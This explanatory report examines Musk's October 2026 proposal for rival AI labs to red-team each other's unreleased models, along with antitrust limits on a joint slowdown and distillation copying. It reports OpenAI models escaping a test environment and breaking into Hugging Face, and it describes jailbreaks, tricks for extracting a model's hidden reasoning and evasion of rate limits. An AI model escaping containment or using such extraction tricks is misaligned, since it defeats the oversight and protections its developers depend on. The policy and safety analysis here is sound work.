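# Elon Musk's October 2026 podcast remarks: checks between rival AI labs, Sam Altman and the simulation estimate

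## What Musk said and what he proposed

On 20 October 2026, the biographer Walter Isaacson opened a new podcast, *The Builders*, with an interview with Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and controls a large American AI company. Musk proposed that the leading AI companies talk to each other every week and let their competitors test each new model before its public release. He also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deceptive, and put the chance that we live in a computer simulation at 50%.

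Headlines focused on Musk's simulation estimate and his remark about Altman. His proposal for checks between rival AI labs got less attention, although he had been making versions of it since July and it is the only one of the three statements that anyone could act on.

### The people and the companies

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Musk helped launch the company in 2015 and left in 2018 after disagreements with the other founders (Fortune, 2024). It began as a non-profit, and in 2016 Gizmodo described its aim as developing friendly rather than harmful AI. OpenAI has since moved to a for-profit structure. Musk objects to the change, and he and Altman have fought over it online and in court (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, Fortune, July 2026).

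Anthropic makes the Claude models. A group of researchers who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, with safety as their declared priority. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive.

Musk's own AI company makes the Grok models. He founded it as xAI in 2023 and folded it into SpaceX earlier in 2026. By August it was releasing models under the name SpaceXAI (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). On 4 October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). Musk gave no date for the switch (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI*, 2026), so SpaceXAI remains the safest name. Many journalists still call the company xAI.

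A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all train frontier models, and people in the industry call companies like these "labs".

Isaacson teaches history at Tulane University, formerly ran CNN and the Aspen Institute, and spent two years with Musk for a biography published in 2023 (Hoover Institution, *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson*, 2026). He told Allen (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*, that he started the podcast to press the people building AI on its dangers. He called Musk an amazing engineer, but also "too prone to darkness and conspiracies when it comes to politics and people", which is relevant to Musk's judgments of his rivals.

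### The interview

Publications give slightly different release dates. The production company, Kaleidoscope, announced on 14 October that the series was "debuting today", in a press release preserved as Podnews' *Walter Isaacson's New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (2026). On 17 October Allen wrote that it would premiere the coming Tuesday, the 20th, and Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) gives 20 October for the Musk episode. TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, another Chinese rendering of the conversation, gives 23 October. That cannot be right, because Rockweew's *Elon Musk diz que há 50% de chance de vivermos em uma* (2026), on the Brazilian site TecStudio, had already described the episode on the afternoon of the 20th.

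TMTPost's version shows the order of the talk better. Isaacson began with Musk's apparent wavering between treating AI as a threat to human survival and treating it as a business. Musk replied that he sees some probability of such a threat but can't stop the technology, so he could either take part or watch. He said taking part was more interesting and might give him a chance to steer it.

Asked what he would steer towards, Musk named truth-seeking and curiosity. He thinks it is dangerous to make an AI accept two things that cannot both be true. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to bring the astronauts to a monolith and to keep the monolith secret from them. HAL resolves the conflict by killing the crew, so that it can deliver them without their learning anything. Musk also argued that a curious AI would want humanity to continue so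 that it could see what becomes of it.

The conversation then turned to the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our world is a computation run by another civilisation. Musk said that whoever runs simulations would cut the boring ones short, so our existence suggests that ours is interesting. He then gave the figure of 50%, the midpoint between two dinner guests' answers. It was an aside, and his later proposal does not depend on it.

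Isaacson then asked whether machines would end up in charge. Musk doubted that people could give orders to an AI thousands or millions of times more intelligent than they are, and compared our likely position with that of chimpanzees, whose daily affairs humans mostly leave alone. Isaacson pointed out the irony that Musk, who fears AI, had started OpenAI, that Anthropic had grown out of it, and that both had sped up the technology. Musk agreed. He added that he had supplied Anthropic with computing power it badly needed, after meeting its staff to see whether anyone set off what he calls his evil detector. Rockweew reports that no one did, and that Musk described everyone he had met there as nice and conscientious. In TMTPost's version, Musk concedes that the detector is not very accurate.

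Regulation came up only at this point. Isaacson observed that Congress has trouble with this kind of technology and asked what might work instead. Musk answered with the weekly calls and the tests by competitors. Isaacson then asked whether Musk could talk to Altman about such coordination, and Musk said that Altman was "so deceptive", in the English wording that appears in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive' and Claims We Have a* (2026). The plan needs the large labs to cooperate, and OpenAI is among the largest. Musk was explaining why he did not expect to manage that with Altman, who runs OpenAI.

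### The proposal step by step

Rockweew and TMTPost agree on the outline of what Musk suggested, and TMTPost supplies the timing. In order, it runs as follows.

1. The leading labs hold a call every week.
2. About a week before a lab releases a new model, it opens the model to its competitors. Permission to use a model before the public can is known as early access.
3. The competitors try to make the model do harm or fail, in order to find its faults. The trade term for this is red-teaming.
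4. A competitor that finds a dangerous fault tells the developer.
5. The developer repairs the fault and then launches the model.

The core of the plan is a cross-lab check, in which one lab tests a competing lab's model. The calls could go ahead without it, and several labs already share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Letting a competitor use an unfinished product is a much larger step. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Forum members do not share unreleased models with one another.

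Musk gave the example of a competitor reporting that it had managed to make a nuclear bomb with your AI. You would then know, he said, that you had to fix this before releasing the model.

If a red team brought back answers that could help someone build a bomb, the developer would want to know whether they were accurate. A rival lab is badly placed to judge this, because in the United States the detailed knowledge of weapon design is classified, and the people who hold it work for the government or under its clearance. An AI company's engineers could quickly confirm other faults on their own machines, such as a model writing working attack software on request. Musk's example comes from one of the few fields in which officials know more than the labs do.

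The example also indicates that the plan suits the danger of misuse, because a tester can pose as a malicious user, ask for something forbidden and see how the model responds. It is much harder to find out in a week whether a system far more intelligent than its makers would obey them, which was the worry Musk had voiced a few minutes earlier. Cross-lab checks could make the next model safer to sell without doing much about that worry, which had led him to call AI a threat to survival.

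### The version of July 2026

Musk had described the same idea to *The Economist* three months earlier, in an interview with its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, on 20 July. The magazine published the conversation three days later. As quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk said the most immediate step would be for the leading AI companies to have "some sort of call" every few weeks to discuss "any safety and security issues". Competitors would get a week or two of early access to each new model so that they could "keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company had flagged a security problem and the developer was not working to address it.

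When Minton Beddoes asked how soon this should start, Musk answered "immediately" and said that even six months is a long delay given how fast the companies are moving. He was not reacting to a particular scandal. OpenAI disclosed only after the recording that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Musk returned to the subject in September on the *All-In* podcast, though the source for this is thin, a summary posted by a forum user. According to *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review, Starship* (SmokingJoe, 2026), he called for "peer review" in which the major AI companies test each other's models for safety and to prevent deception, and compared it to the rating system for films.

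In October, Musk restated an earlier idea with some changes. The calls were now weekly instead of every few weeks, and the early access period was at the short end of the July range. In July, government was the last resort. Neither Rockweew nor TMTPost mentions that role in October, but both accounts are condensed, so the omission is weak evidence that Musk had dropped it.

His attitude to Altman had changed more. In July Musk acknowledged that the plan would require the two of them to put their quarrel aside, and he sounded ready to, saying "if we have to talk, we'll talk". By October, in TMTPost's account, relations between them were too bad for them to talk. Two weeks before the episode, IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a 'Bully' Who Only Respects People* (2026) reported that Altman had called Musk a bully but said he was still willing to work with him.

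The plan also does not seem to have moved forward since July, when Musk wanted it in place immediately. In October he told Isaacson that he was thinking of raising it with Anthropic, which was already buying computing power from him and whose staff he had just praised. If he had not yet raised it with his friendliest competitor, there was probably no working arrangement with any of them.

### Musk's reasons

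Musk relies most on the argument that regulation is too slow. He told Isaacson that setting up a regulator takes a long time and that rules cannot be written as fast as new models arrive. In July he had pointed to the stream of announcements, "sometimes multiple per day". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI had indeed all released new models in the month before that interview. A law that takes two years to pass would have to govern systems that nobody had seen when drafting began. But the argument is weaker against a government office that tests each model as it arrives than against detailed rules fixed in advance, because such an office could work to the same one-week timetable that Musk sets for the labs.

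He also argues against that office on the ground that officials lack the expertise. He said in July that it is hard for someone in government who lacks deep technical understanding and "isn't driving the frontier of AI" to know whether a model should come out. By then, Trump had signed a June executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government oversight of unreleased models. OpenAI had also previewed its GPT-5.6 Sol model to the government before launch, though it described this as a short-term step that it did not expect to become standard.

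The point about expertise has some merit, because the people who know best how to break a frontier model are mostly the people who build them, and most of those work at a handful of companies. But it is in tension with the rest of the July plan. If the government steps in when one lab reports a fault and another declines to fix it, officials will have to judge the cases on which two expert companies disagree, which will tend to be the hard ones. Government intervention, Musk's last resort, therefore requires a government that understands the technology, and such a government could presumably do some of the testing as well.

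Musk's distrust of government extends well beyond AI. He spent four months in the White House in 2025 leading DOGE, an effort to cut federal spending, and he told Isaacson that the experience had shown there was "no way we were gonna solve the deficit from within the government". He said nobody in authority was willing to make the enemies that cutting requires. The same complaint could apply to an AI regulator that has to delay a popular product, but it applies at least as well to a company that has to delay its own.

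Musk summed up the case for using competitors as keeping each other honest. Rival labs have the skill to check each other because they build the same kind of system. They also have a motive, since a company gains when it can show that another company's product is dangerous. An in-house safety team has the skill too, but its employer loses money on every week of delay, while a competitor loses nothing. This incentive is the strongest part of the proposal and also the most open to abuse, because a competitor that profits from a rival's delay has a reason to find faults whether or not they are serious.

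### What Musk left open

The phrase "the leading AI companies" does not specify which companies are included. Rockweew reports that Musk meant the large labs in the United States, which would exclude Chinese developers. Even among American companies, the number could vary widely. Four of them had released models in the month before the July interview. The Frontier Model Forum had six members at that time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Adding Musk's company, SpaceXAI, which was not a member, would make seven.

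The work grows quickly with the number of labs. If every lab opens each new model to every other lab, four labs make 12 checks for each round of releases, and seven labs make 42. At the July 2026 pace of roughly one release a month from each lab, with four participants, every lab would receive three rival models a month and have each for a week or two. Its red team would hardly have time for anything else, including the lab's own next model. Musk has not said whether all competitors would test every model or take turns.

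Musk also gave no role, in either the July or the October version of his plan, to independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models but do not build competing ones. They have less to gain from a delay than a rival lab does, and no product of their own to improve with what they learn. Adding them would require little change to the plan, so their omission is a little odd.

A lab could give competitors access through the same interface that customers will use, with the safeguards switched on. These are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. Testing with them on shows how the finished product behaves, although a few dozen testers in one week will miss tricks that millions of users find later. A lab could also switch the safeguards off, so that testers see what the model can do once somebody gets past them. This is a better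 test of the bomb risk, but it gives a competitor a more dangerous tool. Either way, the competitor could keep the model's answers from its week of early access and train its own system on them. This is called distillation, and it copies some of the first model's abilities.

Musk's timetable also leaves little time for repairs. He has testing begin a week before release and repairs finish before release, so both must fit into the same seven days. A developer might have time to fix a fault that a competitor reports on the second day, but not one found on the sixth, and retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability can take longer than a week. The plan would therefore often depend on whether the company is willing to delay the release.

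Deciding which faults should count is harder than the nuclear example suggests. Everybody agrees that a model should not help build a bomb, but there would be less agreement about a model that gives a chemistry student slightly too much detail, or one that misleads a user about what it has done. Labs also differ over what safety means. Musk considers truth-seeking central to it, so a SpaceXAI tester might report as a serious fault something that Anthropic considers a reasonable policy, and the reverse could just as easily happen. Some dangers also arise too early for this kind of check. The Hugging Face breach, for example, took place during one of OpenAI's own internal tests.

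Finally, someone has to decide what happens after a fault is found. In the October version, Musk seems to assume that a developer told of a fault would repair it. His July version would have referred a developer that refused to the government, but it didn't specify how serious a fault must be, how long the developer would have to deal with it, or what the government could then order. The comparison with film ratings suggests a weaker check. The film industry's trade association runs the American rating system, no law requires it, and a studio may release a film with any rating or none. If AI companies copied that model, competitors could warn the public about a dangerous system, but the lab that built it would still decide when to release it.

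## Regular safety calls between rival companies

The weekly call would be the easiest part of Musk's plan to start, because most of the companies he has in mind already warn each other about some dangers. They do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that launched in July 2023. The difficulty is mostly legal, because competitors are usually allowed to discuss safety faults but not to agree to hold back their products. In September 2026 the heads of four labs publicly endorsed something close to such an agreement.

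### What the labs already tell each other

SpaceXAI was not one of the Forum's six members in July. No report of it joining since has turned up, so Musk's company is probably still outside the arrangement closest to what he is asking for.

All the members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and *Progress Update* list what the agreement covers:

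- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in what a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who seems to be responsible and how they went about it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacking computer systems, or acting without human direction.

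Musk's example of a model that helps someone build a nuclear bomb would count as a capability of concern.

Sharing is voluntary, so a firm first decides whether its finding falls within the agreed scope and whether to tell the others. It is unclear whether reports go through the Forum's staff or directly between the companies' security teams, and whether a firm that receives one has to act on it. The Forum says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and its own assessment is that this has helped them protect their models.

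One example has become public in some detail. *Frontier Model Forum*, a business-advice article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced on 6 April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share methods for detecting distillation by Chinese developers, along with information about users who broke their terms of service. This was a fairly easy case for cooperation. The three companies faced the same outsiders, and all stood to lose money. None had to admit a fault in its own model or tell a rival that its product was dangerous, both of which Musk's calls would regularly require.

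Members do not share their unreleased models, so a company can warn the others about problems it finds in its own model, but the others do not check that model for problems it missed. A weekly call alone would not change that. It would make it easier to notice when a company says nothing, which matters in a voluntary system, and it would bring in SpaceXAI.

### Whether the other labs have taken up the idea

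It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta has answered Musk's proposal directly, but OpenAI has described something similar. In mid-September its head of policy, Chris Lehane, told Bloomberg that the top labs had been working together to "prioritize safety". *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the collaboration had been going on for several weeks and names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners, but not Musk's company or Meta.

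This work began several weeks before mid-September, after Musk's July interview. He may have prompted it, but the timing is weak evidence, because the labs had other reasons to talk. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, and employees across the industry were petitioning for a slower pace. It is also unclear whether the cooperation involves regular calls, so the call that Musk wanted "immediately" may or may not have taken place.

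### The September calls for a slowdown

People at leading AI companies had been discussing a joint slowdown since early summer. In June, a research arm of Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman said that week that he had discussed the need to slow down.

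Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why the companies did not simply go ahead. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses. A lab that slows down alone gives up customers and leaves the lead to a competitor that may be less careful.

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. He warned that in as little as six months, AI agents could be able to shut down the internet. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds in nine hours.

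Amodei saw the legal problem and wrote that it would help if the government would mediate "or at least enable" talks between the labs. The government would not have to take part, but the companies would need an antitrust waiver, meaning official permission to coordinate. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. When Musk spoke to Isaacson in October and suggested weekly calls between rivals, his company and the three competitors he would most need on those calls had been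 co-defendants for a month.

### Why talking is usually lawful and delaying may not be

The lawsuit relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines how section 1 would apply to AI labs.

A plaintiff has to show an agreement, so a lab that independently delays a model because its staff are worried does not break section 1, even if a competitor makes the same choice a week later.

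If there was an agreement, the result depends heavily on which of two tests the court applies. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider any justification. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that such agreements are very likely to be anticompetitive, but it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some joint rules.

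If one lab tells the others on a call that a certain prompt defeats their safeguards, each company can still build, price and release what it likes, and customers get a safer product sooner. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would find little harm to weigh. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of antitrust law, took a similar view of computer security in 2014, when they said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

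The risk of such calls is that participants share more than safety information. Under Musk's plan, a lab that opens its next model to competitors also tells them roughly when the model will launch and what it can do. Companies that know each other's launch dates can slow down when no rival is about to overtake them, without anyone having to propose it.

An agreement to pause is much more exposed, because its whole purpose is to hold back products. Felstead's main example is a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, labs test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, its lab stops work on it. The other labs are told about the failure and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been dealt with and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

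The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. If each lab decides for itself to pause under public pressure, the risk is low. If they sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an output limit and condemn it per se. Felstead places a third design between these, in which each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to call a pause. He considers it easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still keep another firm's product off the market. He also points out that a pause works only if the labs make commitments, notify each other, verify compliance and punish cheating, all of which are evidence of an agreement.

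Musk's October proposal is near the safe end of this range, because a fault in one lab's model would not require any other lab to stop. It does include one short agreed delay, the week of testing before each release. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is a minor and necessary part of a legitimate joint project, and the week of testing looks like one. A rule that no lab could release a model until its competitors were satisfied would be much harder to defend, because it would let them veto a rival's product.

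In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a version of the argument that safety should count as a defence under antitrust law. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to bad and dangerous engineering. The court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field.

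Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. That is plausible, but a company's lawyers have to plan for the years before a court decides. A losing defendant pays three times the damages, other class actions tend to follow, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal authorities don't. The engineers' case is a serious obstacle to a joint slowdown but matters much less for safety calls, which need no special defence as long as they don't restrain competition.

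### Safety pact or cartel

People who see the September statements as a safety pact mostly rely on the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, presumably because none could be confident that the others would. If that explanation is right, a slowdown needs some form of coordination, and a law that forbids coordination keeps every lab racing whether it wants to or not. Two other facts count in the companies' favour: they made their case in public, which price-fixers don't usually do, and Amodei asked for permission.

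The plaintiffs answer that a company may slow down on its own but may not take the "shortcut" of arranging for its competitors to slow down too. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also cited safety, saying AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control how safe it is.

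The plaintiffs' evidence has gaps. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. A proposal followed by three endorsements on the same day is more than coincidence, but the companies could agree that the industry ought to slow down without promising to do it. Amodei's remark about a waiver can support either side, because it suggests both that he knew a deal would be unlawful and that he did not think he had made one. Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait probably helps the plaintiffs most. They would still have to prove that at least one company slowed down and that subscribers lost something as a result.

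The Trump administration has so far sided with the sceptics. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect the leading companies from challengers, and the exemption would let those companies coordinate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and that it was the first public sign of the administration's view. The administration was still critical in October. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had by then asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

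Ferguson's objection works well against that package but less well against Musk's plan, which asks for neither detailed regulation nor an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, but even they suggest how to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. The prisoner's dilemma is a strong argument that someone needs to coordinate the labs, but a much weaker argument that the labs should do it themselves, since they would profit from agreeing to compete less whether or not it made anyone safer.

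### How the companies could lower the risk

The simplest precaution is to limit what the calls cover. The Forum's three categories already do this, and a lawyer on the call could stop anyone who started discussing prices, customers or launch plans.

A neutral host that does not build models could collect the reports, remove commercial details and pass on the rest. It could also schedule tests without revealing launch dates. The Forum might do the job, but its members are large developers, so although it is neutral among them, it is not neutral between them and a start-up that wants to compete. Smaller companies would have reason to complain if the leaders learned of dangerous faults on the calls and everyone else found out later.

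The labs could also ask the authorities to review the calls in advance. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents a private lawsuit like the one from September, though a favourable letter would make the companies' good faith easier to show. The process can take months, but the labs would need only one letter for the format of the weekly calls.

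Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred this route. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them whether a joint slowdown for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that officials would start weighing competition against benefits they lack the expertise to judge, and a third wished for more confidence in today's agencies. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs.

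Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). An existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, might protect some of that work. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Joint testing of models could plausibly qualify, but an agreement about when to sell them generally would not, because the law excludes most restrictions on marketing.

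A statutory exemption would give the most certainty but is the hardest to get. Senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it to cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that orders developers to stop when a model crosses a defined threshold of danger, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Amodei moved toward this in November with a plan for legislation. Safety calls could start without an exemption or a new law if the companies discussed only faults and repairs.

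An American exemption would not exempt the companies from EU law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition within the EU, including agreements between American companies that sell there. It makes an exception for agreements that promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions go no further than necessary and substantial competition remains. A well-run exchange about safety faults would probably not need this exception, but a joint slowdown would, and the companies would have to prove that they met its conditions.

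## Giving competitors access to an unreleased model

A lab that gives competitors access to its model a week before release, through the same interface customers will use, gives away less than it seems to, because they could buy the same access a week later. It gives away much more if testers also get the model's full reasoning, a version without safeguards or a copy of the model itself, and they need some of this extra access to find the most serious faults. Musk has not said how much access he has in mind.

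### What testers could see

With ordinary queries, testers type prompts and read the answers with all safeguards on. They can find jailbreaks, harmful advice and AI agents that do things nobody asked for. They can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it, so they learn little about what would happen if someone got past the filter. The developer lets competitors see the model's answers and learn what it can do a week early.

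Competitors might also be testing a weakened product without knowing it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June announcement that its Fable 5 model would have hidden safeguards against work on competing models. The safeguards would make some answers less effective, for instance by altering the prompt, and Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A rival lab would probably be among them. If it tested how well Fable 5 does AI research, the safeguards could lead it to report that the model was less capable than it is.

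A developer can also reduce the safeguards by switching off filters or supplying a version with less refusal training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did to some extent when they tested each other's public models in 2025. Reducing the safeguards tests Musk's bomb example better, but it also makes the model easier to copy. Anthropic (2026) describes in its September threat intelligence report how the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's model, which they judged less well protected.

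Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read this text may catch a model that gives a harmless answer for a bad reason, such as having noticed that it is being tested. The text is some of the best available evidence about deception, and also what copiers want most. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's research by 许, reports that models trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while models trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Without the score before any copying, it is hard to say how much of the benefit the summaries removed, but they clearly did not remove all the value of the full text.

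If competitors had the developer's internal test results, they could skip what it has already tried and spend their week on what it hasn't tested. The results would also show them which weaknesses the developer knows about, and might include the test questions, which a competitor could use to train its own model to pass the tests. Labs already publish part of this material in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests.

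Testers would learn the most from access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. They could retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, study its internal activity and run as many tests as their computers allow. But they would also have the whole product, and the developer would have no reliable way to take it back. A lab would be reckless to give a competitor its weights, though it could let outsiders run some of the same tests on the lab's own computers.

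### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it with only the text of the teacher's answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), a paper on defences against distillation, assumes a copier who sees neither the teacher's weights nor the probabilities it gave to other possible words.

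The copier first writes many prompts that exercise a valuable skill, such as coding or using software tools. It saves the teacher's answers, with the reasoning if available, and discards the bad ones. The copier then trains the student to predict each saved answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token. Reducing this sum makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning between tags by adding a fixed instruction to every request, which made the transcripts easy to turn into this kind of training data.

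A copier can also use the teacher model as a judge. The student model attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that scored well. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese lab DeepSeek of using Claude in this way. Scores are short, so a developer that only looks for long, detailed answers could miss them.

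Copying a model may spread dangerous abilities as well as cost its developer money. Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's exchanges can gain biological or hacking abilities even when those exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is plausible.

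People disagree about how much distillation helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* considers the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February negligible. Anthropic reports significant gains from fewer exchanges than it saw in the campaigns it described in September, the smallest of which had more than 400,000. A competitor with a week of early access could easily collect between 150,000 and 400,000 exchanges.

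### Why limits and logs are not enough

A rate limit restricts how much one account can use a model. Copiers get around it by opening many accounts, often through proxy services that resell access under false identities. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Copiers can also buy conversations other people have had with the model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct attacks.

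The testers Musk proposes would be known companies with assigned accounts, so a developer could enforce a limit on them much more easily than on strangers. Logs would be less useful, though. Anthropic recognises copiers by huge numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and a good red team produces much the same pattern when it tries thousands of variations on a jailbreak. Logs also record only what left the developer's system, so the developer couldn't tell from them whether the competitor later trained on it.

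Hiding the reasoning helps, but copiers have found ways to get it back. Claude returned a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning, according to Anthropic. Another lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the few that worked in a larger attack.

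Anthropic has since improved its defences by stopping new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning, training classifiers to block extraction attempts, and charging for blocked requests. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, October 2026) estimates from early evidence that copiers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. If that reduction applied evenly to a campaign of 150 million exchanges, the copier would still get the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million. The defences also cost Anthropic revenue, since 许 reports that it turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens.

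Researchers have tried to make the reasoning itself less useful for training a student model. One method, antidistillation sampling, steers the teacher towards words that still lead to the right answer but teach the student less. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that this works much less well if the copier gives more weight to the most instructive transcripts. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* shows that the method can also make the teacher switch languages partway through answering an English question. That would make it poorly suited to safety tests, where testers need to understand the reasoning.

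### The disputes over copying

OpenAI has complained about copying since early 2025. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax.

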